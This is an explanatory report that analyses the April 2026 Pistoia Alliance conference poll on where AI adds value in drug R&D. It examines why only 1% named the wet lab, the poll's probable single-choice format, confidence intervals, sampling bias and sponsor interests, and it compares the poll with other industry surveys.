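# The April 2026 Pistoia Alliance poll on the value of AI in the wet lab

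## What is the Pistoia Alliance poll, and what did it report?

In April 2026 the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit association of drug companies, software vendors and research institutions, polled delegates at its London conference about artificial intelligence (AI) in drug R&D. Drug R&D runs from choosing a biological target through laboratory research and clinical trials to applying for approval. Only 1% of respondents reported value from AI in the wet lab, where people or robots handle physical samples such as cells, chemicals and tissue. More than half (54%) said AI most benefited teams that work on reporting and regulatory submissions, which are the documents a company files with an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to run a trial or sell a drug. Most respondents (69%) lacked clear metrics for AI's effect on the cost or time of drug R&D, so many of these judgements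 probably rest on impression.

The figures first appeared in the Pistoia Alliance's *London 2026 Conference Press Release* (2026), under a headline that contrasted regulatory teams with the wet lab. The trade magazine R&D World reported the 1% figure the same day in *New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI's value* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). The article described the figure as 1% "of professionals", which overgeneralizes from a vote among delegates at one conference.

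### The organisation behind the poll

The Alliance began when representatives of four competitors, AstraZeneca, GSK, Novartis and Pfizer, met at a conference in Pistoia, Italy, according to *Elsevier supports Pistoia Alliance in accelerating safe and responsible AI*, a page from the scientific publisher Elsevier, which is a member. That page dates the incorporation to 2009, but the Pistoia Alliance gives 2008. The founders wanted to share work on what the industry calls pre-competitive problems, such as data formats, which no company expects to gain an edge by solving alone. Members pool money and staff on these problems and keep their own compounds and results to themselves.

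The Alliance registers its membership with the US government because rivals who cooperate risk antitrust suits. Under the arrangement in the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026), someone who wins an antitrust case against the venture can, in specified circumstances, recover only actual damages instead of the triple damages that are usual in the US.

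The Pistoia Alliance now has more than 200 member organisations. It lists 18 of the largest drug companies by R&D spending, along with Google, Amazon and IBM, makers of laboratory software such as Benchling and Sapio Sciences, the instrument company Thermo Fisher Scientific, universities, and patient charities such as the Cystic Fibrosis Trust. Companies pay between $8,400 and $63,000 a year, depending on their size. Drug companies and vendors hold seats on the board, and the chairman in 2025, Chris Waller, came from EPAM Systems, a software engineering firm.

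An organisation like the Pistoia Alliance gains when companies conclude that they need to collaborate. ProPublica's *Pistoia Alliance* page lists it as a business league, the US tax category that also covers chambers of commerce. In the year to June 2025 it took in $2.335 million in membership dues and spent $3.70 million on running the organisation and its programmes, according to its annual report, *Collaboration Delivered* (2025). Membership development and marketing accounted for 30% of that spending. The Alliance was also raising money at the time for the second phase of a project on AI in the life sciences, and preparing another. For their fees, drug companies get to share costs and vendors get the chance to "build customer relationships", according to the Alliance's *Become a member* page. *What Pistoia Alliance's AI Poll Reveals About Industry Readiness And Regulatory Confidence*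 (Upton and Proch, 2026) discusses a poll that the Alliance ran a month after the London one. Becky Upton, the Alliance's president, expects the results of that later poll to help direct future projects and communities.

None of this makes the figures wrong. The Alliance's interests are also mixed, since several of its dues-paying vendors sell AI for laboratories and the 1% figure is bad publicity for them. Its interest matters mostly for the commentary, which proposes a remedy that the Alliance supplies.

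### How the Alliance ran the poll

The conference was held at the Royal Society of Medicine on 13 and 14 April 2026 and drew roughly 300 people from drug companies, biotech firms and technology providers. The public summary of the Pistoia Alliance's *London Conference Insights Report* (2026) describes live polling of the audience over the two days, in partnership with Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy and Alliance member that sponsored the poll.

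Ten keynote speakers from AstraZeneca, Roche, Elsevier, Trinity College Dublin, the Wellcome Sanger Institute and London & Partners addressed the delegates. The second day split into four streams: semantic data (data with agreed, machine-readable meanings), late-stage R&D, practical AI and machine learning, and the exchange of data and regulatory submissions. No stream had the laboratory in its title, though speakers in the last one discussed data from animal studies and from the methods that might replace them.

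The press release followed on 29 April. On 7 May the Alliance published a resource page for the poll, *AI Impact and Value Poll* (2026), with a link to a file of results. That file could not be obtained, so the exact questions, the answer options and the number of votes are unknown. The figure of 300 is the conference attendance, and the public announcements don't state how many attendees voted. The results file might not include vote counts either. For its May poll, at a clinical trials congress in London, the Alliance published *AI Adoption Within Clinical Trials* (2026), which lists every question and answer option with its percentage but gives no vote counts.

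### The published figures

The table lists the nine percentages in the press release, with the Alliance's own phrases in quotation marks. It groups them by subject for easier reading, and the groups may not match the questions shown on screen.

| Subject | Share | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 30% | Organisation "has implemented an enterprise-wide AI platform" |
| Measurement | 69% | "lack clear metrics to assess AI's impact" on the cost or time of drug R&D |
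| Benefit | 54% | Teams on "regulatory submissions and reporting" are "seeing the greatest benefits from AI" |
| Benefit | 21% | "research analysis teams", named alongside the regulatory teams |
| Benefit | 13% | "cited value in automating scientific workflows and experiments" |
| Benefit | 4% | "report tangible benefits of AI for R&D leadership" |
| Benefit | 1% | "report value in the wet lab" |
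| Priorities | 59% | Companies "need to prioritize data quality and accessibility" |
| Priorities | 22% | "highlight AI adoption and change management" |

An enterprise-wide AI platform is an AI system available to everyone in an organisation, so the 30% measures availability rather than use. Change management, in the last row, is the work of getting staff to adopt a new way of working.

The wording of the benefit rows shifts from "greatest benefits" to "value" to "tangible benefits". The meaning of the 1% depends on whether delegates were naming the place where AI helps most or every place where it helps at all. The 4% is also described inconsistently. In the press release it concerns benefits for R&D leadership, which sounds like one group of people among several. In the summary of the conference report, the same 4% "report tangible R&D benefits to date", which is a much harsher verdict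 because it covers R&D as a whole. These descriptions cannot both accurately reflect the same question.

### Where the wet lab sits in drug R&D

The rows of the table cover different stages of a process that usually takes more than a decade. It starts with a target, most often a protein, whose activity researchers hope to change to treat a disease. Biologists gather evidence that changing it would help. Researchers then test large collections of compounds against the target, keep the few that have some effect, and alter those over many rounds to make them stronger, safer and better able to reach the right tissue. In each round, known as the design-make-test-analyse cycle, chemists design a compound, make it, test it and learn from the result.

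Most compounds fail. *AI in biopharma research*, by the consultancy McKinsey, describes discovery as a pass–fail funnel that loses compounds at every step and is meant to move as many good candidates as possible into clinical development, as fast as possible. A compound that survives enters preclinical studies in cells and animals, which check whether it is safe enough to give to people. In the United States, the company then files an Investigational New Drug application with the FDA and begins clinical trials if the agency doesn't object. Trials normally run in three phases, starting with a small one that studies safety and dose and ending with large ones that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. If the trials succeed, the company applies for approval, using a New Drug Application for most conventional medicines.

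Wet-lab work is most concentrated in the years before the first human trial. Confirming a target, making compounds and testing them all depend on it, as does much of the preclinical programme. It continues during trials, when laboratories analyse participants' blood and tissue and chemists work out how to manufacture the drug in quantity. Dry-lab work, which is research done on computers, such as modelling and data analysis, runs alongside it. In the design-make-test-analyse cycle, designing and analysing are largely dry-lab work, while making and testing are wet-lab work. If a program proposes a thousand molecules overnight, a person or robot still has to make and test those that look worthwhile.

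The work in the top and bottom rows of the benefit figures is more closely connected than it looks. Test-tube and cell experiments (in vitro assays) supply part of the evidence on safety and efficacy in both kinds of FDA application, so the regulatory team is writing up results that the lab produced months or years earlier. AI can shorten the writing without making the experiments any quicker. In *Collaboration Delivered*, the Pistoia Alliance reports that inconsistent data standards have hindered both in vitro testing and regulators' review of it, and it has a joint project with the FDA on the problem.

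Discussion of the poll repeatedly refers to two kinds of AI. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can read, write and answer questions. An AI agent, often built around an LLM, plans and carries out several steps using software tools or instruments. An LLM by itself can work on a regulatory submission, which is mostly text, but it needs a connection to the laboratory to affect an experiment.

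That connection often goes through two pieces of software. Scientists record their experiments in an electronic lab notebook (ELN), and a laboratory information management system (LIMS) tracks samples, tests and results. An agent with access to both could look up which samples have failed a test, find the protocol behind them and draft a new one, without doing any physical lab work. The Alliance's *Harnessing AI To Expedite R&D* page lists a round table on agents in ELN and LIMS workflows, which Yusuke Sato of the Japanese drug company Kyowa Kirin led. A delegate whose company used such a tool might have counted it under the wet lab, automated workflows or research analysis.

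### How the organisers and the sponsor interpreted the results

In the press release, Upton said that success with AI depends on getting "both the data and people elements right", citing the 59% who put data quality and accessibility first and the 22% who chose adoption and change management. She said speakers at the conference had shown that companies can overcome these barriers by combining technical, scientific and regulatory expertise. She also said that "progress depends on collaboration", and that the Alliance has a critical role in it.

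The 59% supports the first half of this claim, but no figure supports the second, and a company can tidy much of its own data without help from its competitors. Upton still has a reasonable case, because a standard for reporting an assay is of little use unless many companies adopt it and the regulator accepts it. The Alliance had been working along these lines before the conference. Pistoia Alliance and Zühlke's *Advancing AI and ML in Life Sciences R&D* (2025), a white paper with another consultancy, has sections headed "Value and ROI Framework" and "Rapid Collaboration Blueprint". ROI, or return on investment, is a project's gain compared with its cost.

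Ammara Gafoor, who heads life sciences data and AI at Thoughtworks, was more interested in speed. She thinks leaders ask how much AI they are using when they should ask how much faster it lets them move. She says teams apply AI to single tasks, such as identifying targets or generating molecules, and nobody sees how the pieces fit together, so AI is "stagnating at the level of local gains". Both examples are mainly dry-lab work, and they illustrate the problem well, because generating molecules faster than the wet lab can test them only moves the delay to the wet lab. But the published figures don't cover how isolated or connected AI projects are, so her claim reflects her experience of the industry more than the poll's results. She recommends rethinking how people and AI work together and building reusable agent capabilities across the enterprise, which is work that a technology consultancy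 like Thoughtworks sells. Thoughtworks promoted a similar lesson from its own survey, with its chief AI officer, Shayan Mohanty, praising companies that make AI "part of their foundation rather than a side project".

Christian Baber, the Alliance's chief portfolio officer, gave the interpretation closest to the poll's figures. He called it a contradiction that organisations report adopting AI across the enterprise while its value fails to reach specialised R&D. He said they mostly use it for traditional natural language processing, the handling of text by computer, in tasks like searching the literature and writing reports. That fits the high figure for regulatory teams, and probably the 21% for research analysis too. The contradiction is milder than he made it sound, because only 30% reported a platform at all, and a platform can be open to everyone without anyone in the laboratory using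 it. Baber made much the same point a few weeks later, telling Buntz (2026), in *Pistoia Alliance on why 69% of life sciences firms can't measure AI's*, that most big drug companies have such a platform but do not use AI enterprise-wide.

Baber was also the only one of the three to mention the laboratory in the press release, and he said just that "there is more to be done" there. He said that regulators have a part to play as well as drug companies, and that regulators are keen to move quickly while keeping patients safe. He wanted them to work with the Alliance on the data and standards that AI needs.

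In the summary of its conference report, the Pistoia Alliance went further than any of its speakers did in the press release. It wrote that the poll confirms that the constraint is no longer AI capability but data infrastructure and organisational readiness. Delegates chose who benefits from AI and what their companies should prioritise, but no published figure covers what they thought of the tools themselves. A wet-lab score of 1% would also be expected if AI for the bench were not yet good enough. The summary also says that systems of several cooperating agents are already producing compounding productivity returns, which fits poorly with the 4% with tangible benefits to date.

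## What does the 1% figure mean, and how precise is it?

The 1% most likely means that one voter in a hundred picked the wet lab as the place where AI helps most. The other 99% may still see value there. If at most 300 people voted, between one and four of them chose the wet lab, so the figure is a weak basis for any estimate about the industry.

### Why delegates probably had one answer each

The poll question probably allowed only one answer. The Pistoia Alliance (2026) reported that 54% of respondents said regulatory and reporting teams "are seeing the greatest benefits from AI". That wording suggests a question about who benefits most, and such questions usually allow one choice. The shares for regulatory teams, research analysis, automated workflows and the wet lab also add up to only 89%, or 93% if the 4% for R&D leadership belongs to the same question. If delegates could have chosen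 every team that benefited, they would have chosen fewer than one each on average, which is hard to believe at a conference largely about AI. The remaining 7% or 11% may have chosen "none", "don't know" or an option that the Alliance left out of its press release.

The sum of the percentages often shows whether respondents could choose more than one answer. In White & Case's *What are the most reliable metrics for judging the success of AI* (2026), a chart from the law firm's survey of life sciences companies, the shares add up to exactly 200% in every group, so each respondent apparently picked two answers. In the Pistoia Alliance's *AI investment hits a four-year high* (2026), the shares for four barriers to digital change in laboratories add up to 150%, so people could evidently name several.

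The closest match to the London vote is a poll that the Pistoia Alliance ran a month later at a clinical trials congress. The answers to each of its five questions add up to 100%, allowing for rounding. One question asked where AI would have "the greatest impact" on clinical development in the next three to five years, and 1.6% chose the selection of trial sites. The other 98.4% may still expect AI to be useful for choosing sites.

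Because respondents could choose only one answer, the poll could report 1% whether most laboratories gain a little from AI or almost none gain anything. Suppose each of 100 firms sends one delegate, and AI helps at the bench in 60 firms but helps the regulatory team or the data analysts more in 59 of those. Only one delegate would name the wet lab as benefiting most, so the poll would report 1%. It would also report 1% if AI helped at the bench in only one firm, provided the bench benefited more than any other part of that firm.

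The single-choice reading is an inference, because the Alliance's announcements don't give the question's wording. The Alliance might have asked two questions, one about teams (54% and 21%) and another about activities (13% and 1%), which would make the 89% total meaningless. But that would leave 86% of the votes on the second question unreported, and a press release would be unlikely to omit the most popular answer. If delegates could tick everything that applied, the 1% would be as damning as the headlines suggest.

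Christian Baber of the Alliance told Buntz in May that AI was being used more in routine lab tasks such as analysing spectra and flagging purity problems. He said companies were also using it to write code that converts instrument data from one format to another. These tasks deal more with the data a laboratory produces than with the samples themselves, so a delegate could reasonably have counted them under research analysis.

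The poll may also have split support for wet-lab work between two options. The 13% who chose "automating scientific workflows and experiments" could include people thinking of robots that run assays, which ordinarily counts as wet-lab work. If both options appeared in the same question, the share who chose some kind of wet-lab work is between 1% and 14%.

### How the wording drifted

In its headline, the Alliance said that regulatory teams "benefit most from AI", which compares teams, and that only 1% "see value in the wet lab", which sounds like a judgment of the wet lab alone. Most later accounts repeated that judgment without the comparison. In *Why AI in Life Sciences Is Failing the Wet Lab*, published in the trade magazine Lab Manager, Gaulin changed "value" to "tangible value" and described a "near-total absence of perceived value" at the bench. The Alliance had used "tangible" only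 for the 4%.

The most careful account is in the Japanese series *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* ("How will AI change the lives of bioscience researchers?") on BioMedサーカス.com. It describes the 1% as the people who named the wet lab as an area where AI creates value, and adds that a vote in a hall of about 300 people isn't a rigorous survey.

The Alliance's two descriptions of the 4% also matter for the 1%. If the 4% concerns R&D leadership, as in the press release, leadership could be one more option in the question about who benefits. If it concerns R&D as a whole, as in the summary of the Pistoia Alliance's conference report, it must come from a separate question about how much the organisation has gained. It is then hard to reconcile with the 54%, because most delegates could name the team that gains most, yet hardly any reported a tangible gain. Both could be true if "tangible" meant "measured",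 since 69% said they lacked the metrics.

The 69% is a share of respondents, but the headline of Buntz's article gave it as 69% of "life sciences firms". Rock-Torcivia reported both the 69% and the 30% with an AI platform as shares of organisations. In its conference summary, the Alliance also described the 30% of professionals with a platform as "a third of organisations".

The share of people who lack metrics can differ widely from the share of firms that lack them when colleagues attend together. For example, 100 voters could include six people from each of ten large companies that lack metrics and one person from each of 40 small firms, nine of which lack metrics. The poll result would be 69%, although only 19 of the 50 firms (38%) lack metrics. The poll can also understate the share of firms. If the voters were six people from each of five large companies with good metrics and one person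 from each of 70 small firms, 69 of which lack metrics, the result would again be 69%, but the true share of firms would be 92%.

Some voters may not have worked for a drug developer. Rock-Torcivia lists IBM and the FDA among the organisations at the conference, and neither has a drug pipeline whose cost or time it could measure. Others may not have known what their finance department tracks. The published figure doesn't show whether delegates could choose between "We have no metrics" and "I don't know of any".

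### How many votes make 1%?

The Pistoia Alliance's results page describes the vote as a poll "among the 300 delegates", but 300 is the size of the conference, and far fewer people may have voted. The published agenda (Pistoia Alliance, 2026) lists the "Live Survey Sponsored by Thoughtworks" in a 20-minute slot on the first afternoon, between a keynote and a talk from Roche. Delegates who came only for the second day, or who were out of the room during that slot, would have missed it.

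The number of people who answer a conference survey can be far smaller than the number who attend. Communicate magazine's *Delegate Insights Report* (2026) covers a public relations conference that drew almost 400 people, of whom 56 completed the survey. Section's *Where Enterprise AI Actually Stands* (2026) lists 17,000 registrants for an AI conference and 103 people surveyed. A live vote in a hall probably gets a higher response rate, but both reports at least give the number who answered.

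If the Alliance rounded to the nearest whole number, at least 67 people voted on this question in London, because even a single vote out of 66 would round to 2%. If 300 people voted, the 1% could stand for two, three or four votes.

A confidence interval shows how much a share this small could move by chance. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works well for shares close to zero. With p for the observed share, n for the number of votes and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

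(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an impossible lower limit of about −1% for one vote in 100. The table applies the Wilson formula to three possible turnouts.

| People voting | Votes for the wet lab | 95% interval, wet lab | 95% interval, regulatory teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1 | 0.3% to 8.0% | 42% to 65% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 44% to 63% |
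| 300 | 3 | 0.3% to 2.9% | 48% to 60% |

With 100 voters, the published 1% is compatible with a true share above 5%. Two more votes for the wet lab would have tripled the figure. At that turnout, chance could also explain the gap between the wet lab's 1% and the 4% for R&D leadership, or between the 21% for research analysis and the 13% for automated workflows. It could not plausibly explain the gap between 54% and 1%.

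These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every vote as independent. Colleagues who have seen the same AI projects are likely to give similar answers, so their votes carry less information than the same number of votes from strangers. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent votes by dividing the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of voters from each firm and r measures how closely colleagues agree, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (completely). With five voters from each firm and an r of 0.5, 300 votes carry about as much information as 100 independent ones.

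### Who was in the room?

The Wilson formula also assumes that the voters were a random sample of everyone in drug R&D. The Alliance instead polled a convenience sample, people who were easy to reach because they were already at the conference. More votes would narrow the interval but wouldn't reduce the bias from polling an unusual group.

Suppose bench scientists make up 30% of the industry, and one in ten of them, but nobody else, would name the wet lab as the main beneficiary of AI. The true share is then 3%. If bench scientists make up only 10% of the voters, the poll will tend towards 1%. Polling 100,000 people with the same mix of jobs would make the result more precise but would not correct this error.

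The Alliance hasn't published a breakdown of the London voters by job. The programme suggests an audience of data, informatics and technology staff. The first morning had two talks on AI agents, the keynote speakers included the chief information officer of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, and both conference awards went to data scientists. Bench scientists had less reason to come, though the Alliance offered a workshop on digital change in pharmaceutical laboratories the morning after the conference closed. People who work with data and documents see how AI affects that work first-hand, but hear about the bench from others. This probably lowered the wet lab's share of the vote, but nobody can say by how much without knowing who voted.

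Some people in the room also had a reason to promote the laboratory. IDBS, which sells software for recording experiments, sponsored the closing drinks, and the laboratory software firm Sapio Sciences had a speaker at the event. If their staff voted, almost none of them can have chosen the wet lab.

### What a sponsor can change

A sponsor such as Thoughtworks can influence a poll's result without tampering with votes, because the result depends a good deal on the choice of questions and answer options. Questions about enterprise-wide platforms and missing metrics produce findings that a consultancy can use, whatever the percentages. A company that sold laboratory robots might have asked which experiments AI had sped up, and the same delegates could have produced a more positive headline. The Alliance hasn't published who wrote the London questions, so Thoughtworks' influence on them is only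 a possibility.

The Alliance's previous conference poll raises a similar doubt. In Boston in late 2025, the Pistoia Alliance (2025) asked delegates what scientific content their AI systems used and whether their copyright policies were clear. In the announcement, a senior director of the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences to reuse published work, warned that unclear policies could lead to fines. The Alliance didn't name the Center as a sponsor of that poll, but the questions suited the Center's business.

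The Boston headline was also stronger than the result it was based on. According to the headline, one in four professionals "do not know what data their AI models use", but the underlying 27% also included people who knew that their systems relied only on titles and abstracts. In the London headline, the Alliance may again have simplified an answer so much that its meaning changed.

Communicate magazine sent its own survey only to paying delegates, not to speakers, sponsors or event partners. The Alliance could take a similar precaution in a live vote by asking people what kind of organisation they work for and reporting vendors' answers separately.

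### What the poll is still good for

The vote still has some value. The delegates came from companies such as Roche, AstraZeneca, AbbVie and Pfizer, and many of them probably buy, build or run these AI systems. They are better placed than most people to know where the systems have been adopted. The Alliance also has modest aims for this kind of poll. In Upton and Proch, Upton says the Alliance intended the May poll "to capture how industry is feeling", and a show of hands among informed people does that reasonably well.

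The regulatory teams' lead is large enough to withstand a lot of bias. Suppose, as an extreme case, that no bench scientist voted and the voters represented everyone else in the industry accurately. The wet lab would then overtake the regulatory teams only if bench scientists made up more than a third of the industry and all of them named the wet lab. If only half of them named it, and none named the regulatory teams, they would have to make up more than half of the industry.

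The single-choice format doesn't undermine this result either. Anyone who put regulatory teams first must rank them above the wet lab, so at least 54% of the voters hold that view. The wet lab's place at the bottom is much less certain. It could be the second choice of most voters and still get 1%, while research analysis, with 21%, could be the last choice of everyone who didn't put it first. The poll is therefore decent evidence that informed people see more benefit from AI in regulatory writing than at the bench, but poor evidence of how much benefit they see at the bench.

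A better poll would need little more time in the hall. The Alliance would have to define the wet lab on screen, publish the exact wording and the number of votes for each answer, and state who wrote the questions. It could then ask:

- What is your job, and how many days a week do you work with physical samples?
- Which organisation do you work for, and does it develop drugs, sell to companies that do, or regulate them?
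- In the past year, has AI made no difference, a small difference or a large difference to each of these areas: the wet lab, data analysis, regulatory writing and clinical trials? (Each area would get its own answer, with "we don't use it there" and "I don't know" as further options.)
- If AI made a difference in the wet lab, which task did it change?
- Did anyone measure that difference against how the work went before, or is it your impression?
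- Does your organisation measure AI's effect on the cost or time of drug R&D: yes, no or don't know?

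## Do other surveys of the industry agree?

Other surveys from 2025 and 2026 largely agree with the poll that few life sciences companies can show a return from AI, but those that asked about measurement found it more common than the London figures suggest. None made respondents choose between the wet lab and other teams, so they neither confirm nor contradict the poll's 1% figure. The few surveys of laboratories found that AI is already common there, mostly for analysing data.

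### Use, perceived benefit and measured return

AI surveys often seem to contradict each other because they cover different things. For example, a chemist who asks an LLM how to make a compound is using AI. If she thinks it saves her an afternoon a week, she perceives a benefit. Her company has measured a return only once someone has compared the work with how it went before and weighed the gain against the cost of the tool.

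McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) covers all three, with answers from 1,719 people across all industries. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 80% said AI had made them more productive. Only 37% credited AI with any effect on their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of operating profit). The 37% is self-reported, and some respondents were presumably guessing. The same caution applies to every "return" in the surveys below.

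### Who ran the surveys

Three of the surveys are about laboratories. The Pistoia Alliance (2025) runs an annual one, Lab of the Future, with the conference organiser Open Pharma Research. The laboratory software company Cenevo surveyed people who work in or around life sciences labs, and SelectScience published the results in *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* (2026). The market research firm BioInformatics published *2026 Perceptions of AI Survey Insights Beyond the Bench* (2026) and aims its full report at product and sales teams.

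Consultancies ran most of the surveys of executives. Bain's *Life Sciences’ AI Momentum Requires a Workforce Redesign* (2026) draws on a survey it ran with Mayfield Fund, a venture capital firm. Deloitte surveys top executives every year for its life sciences outlook, and it ran a smaller survey in the month of the London conference (Deloitte, 2026). The most recent results are from the consultancy Beghou, summarised in The Biotech Times' *Beghou survey* (2026).

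Companies that sell technology published or publicised most of the more optimistic figures. Raja Shankar of IQVIA, which sells AI services to drug companies, publicised a survey by the research firm IDC in *How Emerging AI Capabilities are Reshaping Life Sciences* (2025). Vultr, which rents out computing power, published *The State of AI in Life Sciences* (2025). Elsevier, which sells data and software to research teams, published *Corporate R&D of the Future* (2026).

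These results tend to suit whoever paid for them. Consultancies report a gap between ambition and results, which companies hire them to close. Technology sellers report widespread adoption, which makes customers without the technology feel behind. Cenevo is a partial exception. Cenevo (2026) calls its product an "agentic lab platform" but reported that only 5% of labs use AI agents in production. It also reported that labs want to connect their software and instruments, and it sells a product for doing that.

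| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pistoia Alliance, Lab of the Future | Published September 2025 | Over 200 people in drug companies, software, services, academia and non-profits | Use of laboratory technology, investment and barriers | 77% expect to use AI within two years |
| Pistoia Alliance's *Half of clinical trial professionals cite trust and regulatory gaps as barrier* (2026) | May 2026 | People at a clinical trials congress, number unpublished | Whether AI is producing ROI in clinical development | 42% see early signs, 23% expect it |
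| Cenevo, in SelectScience | January 2026 | 113 life sciences professionals | Uses of AI in the lab, and how far they have got | 57% use it for data analysis, 5% have agents in production |
| BioInformatics | Published May 2026 | 443 scientists and researchers | Adoption of AI in the lab, and trust in it | Trust in AI's output is a barrier for the majority |
| Bain and Mayfield Fund | Last quarter of 2025 | 133 life sciences executives | Scale of AI and the value from it | 20% consistently deploy it at scale with measurable value |
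| Deloitte, annual outlook | August to September 2025 | 280 top executives, 100 of them in medical technology | Success in scaling AI, and returns | 22% have scaled it, 9% report significant returns |
| Deloitte, midyear | April 2026 | 150 senior executives, 60 of them in medical technology | Progress of AI, and its results | 45% report measurable improvement, including 13% at scale |
| Beghou, in The Biotech Times | Published December 2026 | 180 biopharma leaders | Expected and measured returns | 94% expect ROI within a year, 58% measure returns, 10% report scaled gains |
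| IDC, in Shankar | Report dated April 2025 | Several industries, including 153 people in life sciences | Effect of vendors' AI applications on core operational processes | 73% report "spectacular" or "significant" improvements |
| *Corporate R&D of the Future*, Elsevier | 2026 | R&D professionals in several industries | Use of AI in R&D, and how well it is integrated | 55% use it regularly, 72% call it effectively integrated |
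| Vultr and S&P Global | 2025 | Life sciences organisations | Maturity of AI | 82% are scaling it beyond pilots |
| McKinsey | May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in all industries | Use, productivity and profit | 37% see some effect on operating profit |

Two newer sources might have added to the table. The Pistoia Alliance (2026) opened its 2026 Lab of the Future survey in February, but the figures above come from the 2025 edition. The Alliance also scheduled a Boston conference for 10 and 11 November 2026, but doesn't appear to have released a poll from the event by early December.

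### Do other surveys support the 69%?

Two other surveys put the share without measurements closer to half. In Beghou's survey, 58% measured returns, so about 42% did not. *The AI Value Reckoning* (2026), from the consultancy Wavestone, reports that 46% lack a structured framework for measuring AI's ROI. It lists that figure among others that cover companies in general, so it may not be specific to life sciences.

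The London question was narrower, which could explain most of the difference. The Alliance reported on metrics for AI's effect on the cost or time of drug R&D. A company could know what AI saves in its sales department without having such a metric. Executives are also more likely than conference delegates to know what their company tracks, and perhaps more eager to say that it tracks something.

Deloitte's midyear survey, the closest in date to the London poll, led to much the same conclusion. Deloitte found that deployment was running ahead of many companies' ability to define success, set baselines and track results. In April 2026, 45% of the executives Deloitte surveyed said their AI initiatives had produced measurable improvement, while at most 31% of the London voters had clear metrics, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Deloitte's respondents could count an improvement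 anywhere in the business, and 40% of them worked for makers of medical devices and diagnostics, which don't develop drugs. They could also call an improvement measurable without having measured it.

Of the leaders Beghou surveyed, 94% expect a return within a year but only 58% measure returns, so at least 36% expect a return that their company isn't currently measuring.

The surveys agree more closely on large returns. The share of respondents reporting them was 9% and 13% in Deloitte's two surveys, 10% in Beghou's and 20% in Bain's. With samples of 133 to 280 people, chance could move each figure by three to seven percentage points, and the wording varies from "significant returns" to "scaled gains". But the share was a fifth or less in all four surveys, which had different respondents. London's 4% with tangible benefits is lower than any of these, as one might expect if it refers to R&D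 as a whole, the slowest part of the business.

Deloitte's two results don't show a trend because they measure different things. The 9% from autumn 2025 is the share reporting "significant returns", and the 45% from spring 2026 is the share reporting any measurable improvement.

When Rock-Torcivia reported the London poll, she wrote that multiple independent surveys widely supported its findings, and gave Deloitte's 22% and 9% as an example. Those figures support the claim that returns are rare, but they can't confirm the 1% figure, because the executives Deloitte surveyed were describing AI across their whole companies.

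### What do surveys of laboratories show?

None of the surveys isolates what bench scientists think of AI for bench work. BioInformatics comes closest, because all 443 of its respondents were scientists or researchers and it asked about AI in their day-to-day work, though they could include people who spend their days on data. Its free summary reports that most researchers have trouble trusting what AI produces, but the detailed figures are in the paid report.

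Cenevo's 113 respondents worked in areas from chemistry and biology to clinical research and manufacturing. Of these, 37% worked for large companies and 14% for universities. SelectScience reports the results as percentages of "labs", but Cenevo counted people, and several may have come from the same lab.

Their answers suggest that laboratories use AI more for computer work than for bench work. Fifty-seven percent used AI for data analysis, and a quarter had generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in full production. More than 60% were exploring or piloting AI of some kind. Priorities included designing experiments, automating workflows and keeping track of samples, and a third of respondents still relied on manual operations. Such a lab could use AI every day, and its delegate in London might still not choose the wet lab as the place AI helped most.

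The figures on AI agents are better evidence that the lab is behind other departments. In Cenevo's survey, 5% of respondents had agents in production and another 27% were exploring or piloting them. In Deloitte's midyear survey, 35% reported significant progress with agents, including company-wide roll-outs. McKinsey found that 40% of respondents from large organisations, and 22% from smaller ones, were scaling agents in at least one business function.

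Cenevo's 5% is about six people, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 11%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The wording may explain some of it, because "full production" is stricter than "scaling" or "progress", and an executive may count a launch that lab staff still consider a pilot.

The Alliance's own laboratory survey is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Its respondents included people from software and service companies, some of whom presumably sell to labs. In September 2025 the Alliance said the results showed that AI use "continues to rise", citing the 77% who expected to use it within two years. In February 2026 it said the same survey showed that actual use had stayed largely static from one year to the next. The February account is the better guide because it is based on actual use rather than expectations.

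The closest comparison to London's ranking is a survey by the consultancy ZS, which asked digital and technology leaders where they could prove measurable value from data, digital and AI investments. Only 17% could do so in discovery, compared with about 30% in clinical work and 29% in supply chain and manufacturing. Since discovery includes dry-lab work such as modelling, and ZS also counted digital tools that aren't AI, the share with proof of value from AI in discovery's wet labs is probably well below 17%, though not close to zero. Another 42% expected value in discovery within a year.

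Companies seem willing to pay for discovery before they have that proof. ZS found more leaders planning larger budget increases for discovery and clinical work, even though the payoff is less certain. Capgemini (2026) surveyed 500 executives at large and mid-sized biopharma companies, half of them in early-stage R&D, and reported that AI investment is most common in drug discovery. Its respondents expected AI to generate 60% of drug targets within a decade, up from 12% today. But choosing targets is mainly dry-lab work, and every extra target needs confirming at the bench. All the respondents were directors or above, so even those in early research probably hear about much of the bench work second-hand.

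### How strong is the contrary evidence?

IDC's 73% is the most favourable figure on benefits, but it is hard to interpret. Shankar calls the survey cross-industry, and Rock-Torcivia says 153 participants were from life sciences. Neither makes clear whether the 73% refers to those 153 people or to everyone surveyed. IDC may also have concentrated on early adopters, since its report has "Early Adoption Trends" in the title, and they would probably be more enthusiastic than the industry as a whole.

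If the 73% does describe life sciences, it is compatible with the 1%. IDC's figure concerns core operational processes and applications bought from vendors, and it records how large people judged the improvement to be. A company that used such an application to halve the time it spends drafting reports could fairly call the improvement significant, and its delegate in London would then have voted for the regulatory teams. IDC's result is therefore evidence against reading the 1% to mean that AI does little for drug companies. The 73% is harder to reconcile with a 4% that covers R&D as a whole, unless the improvements were mostly outside R&D or nobody had measured them.

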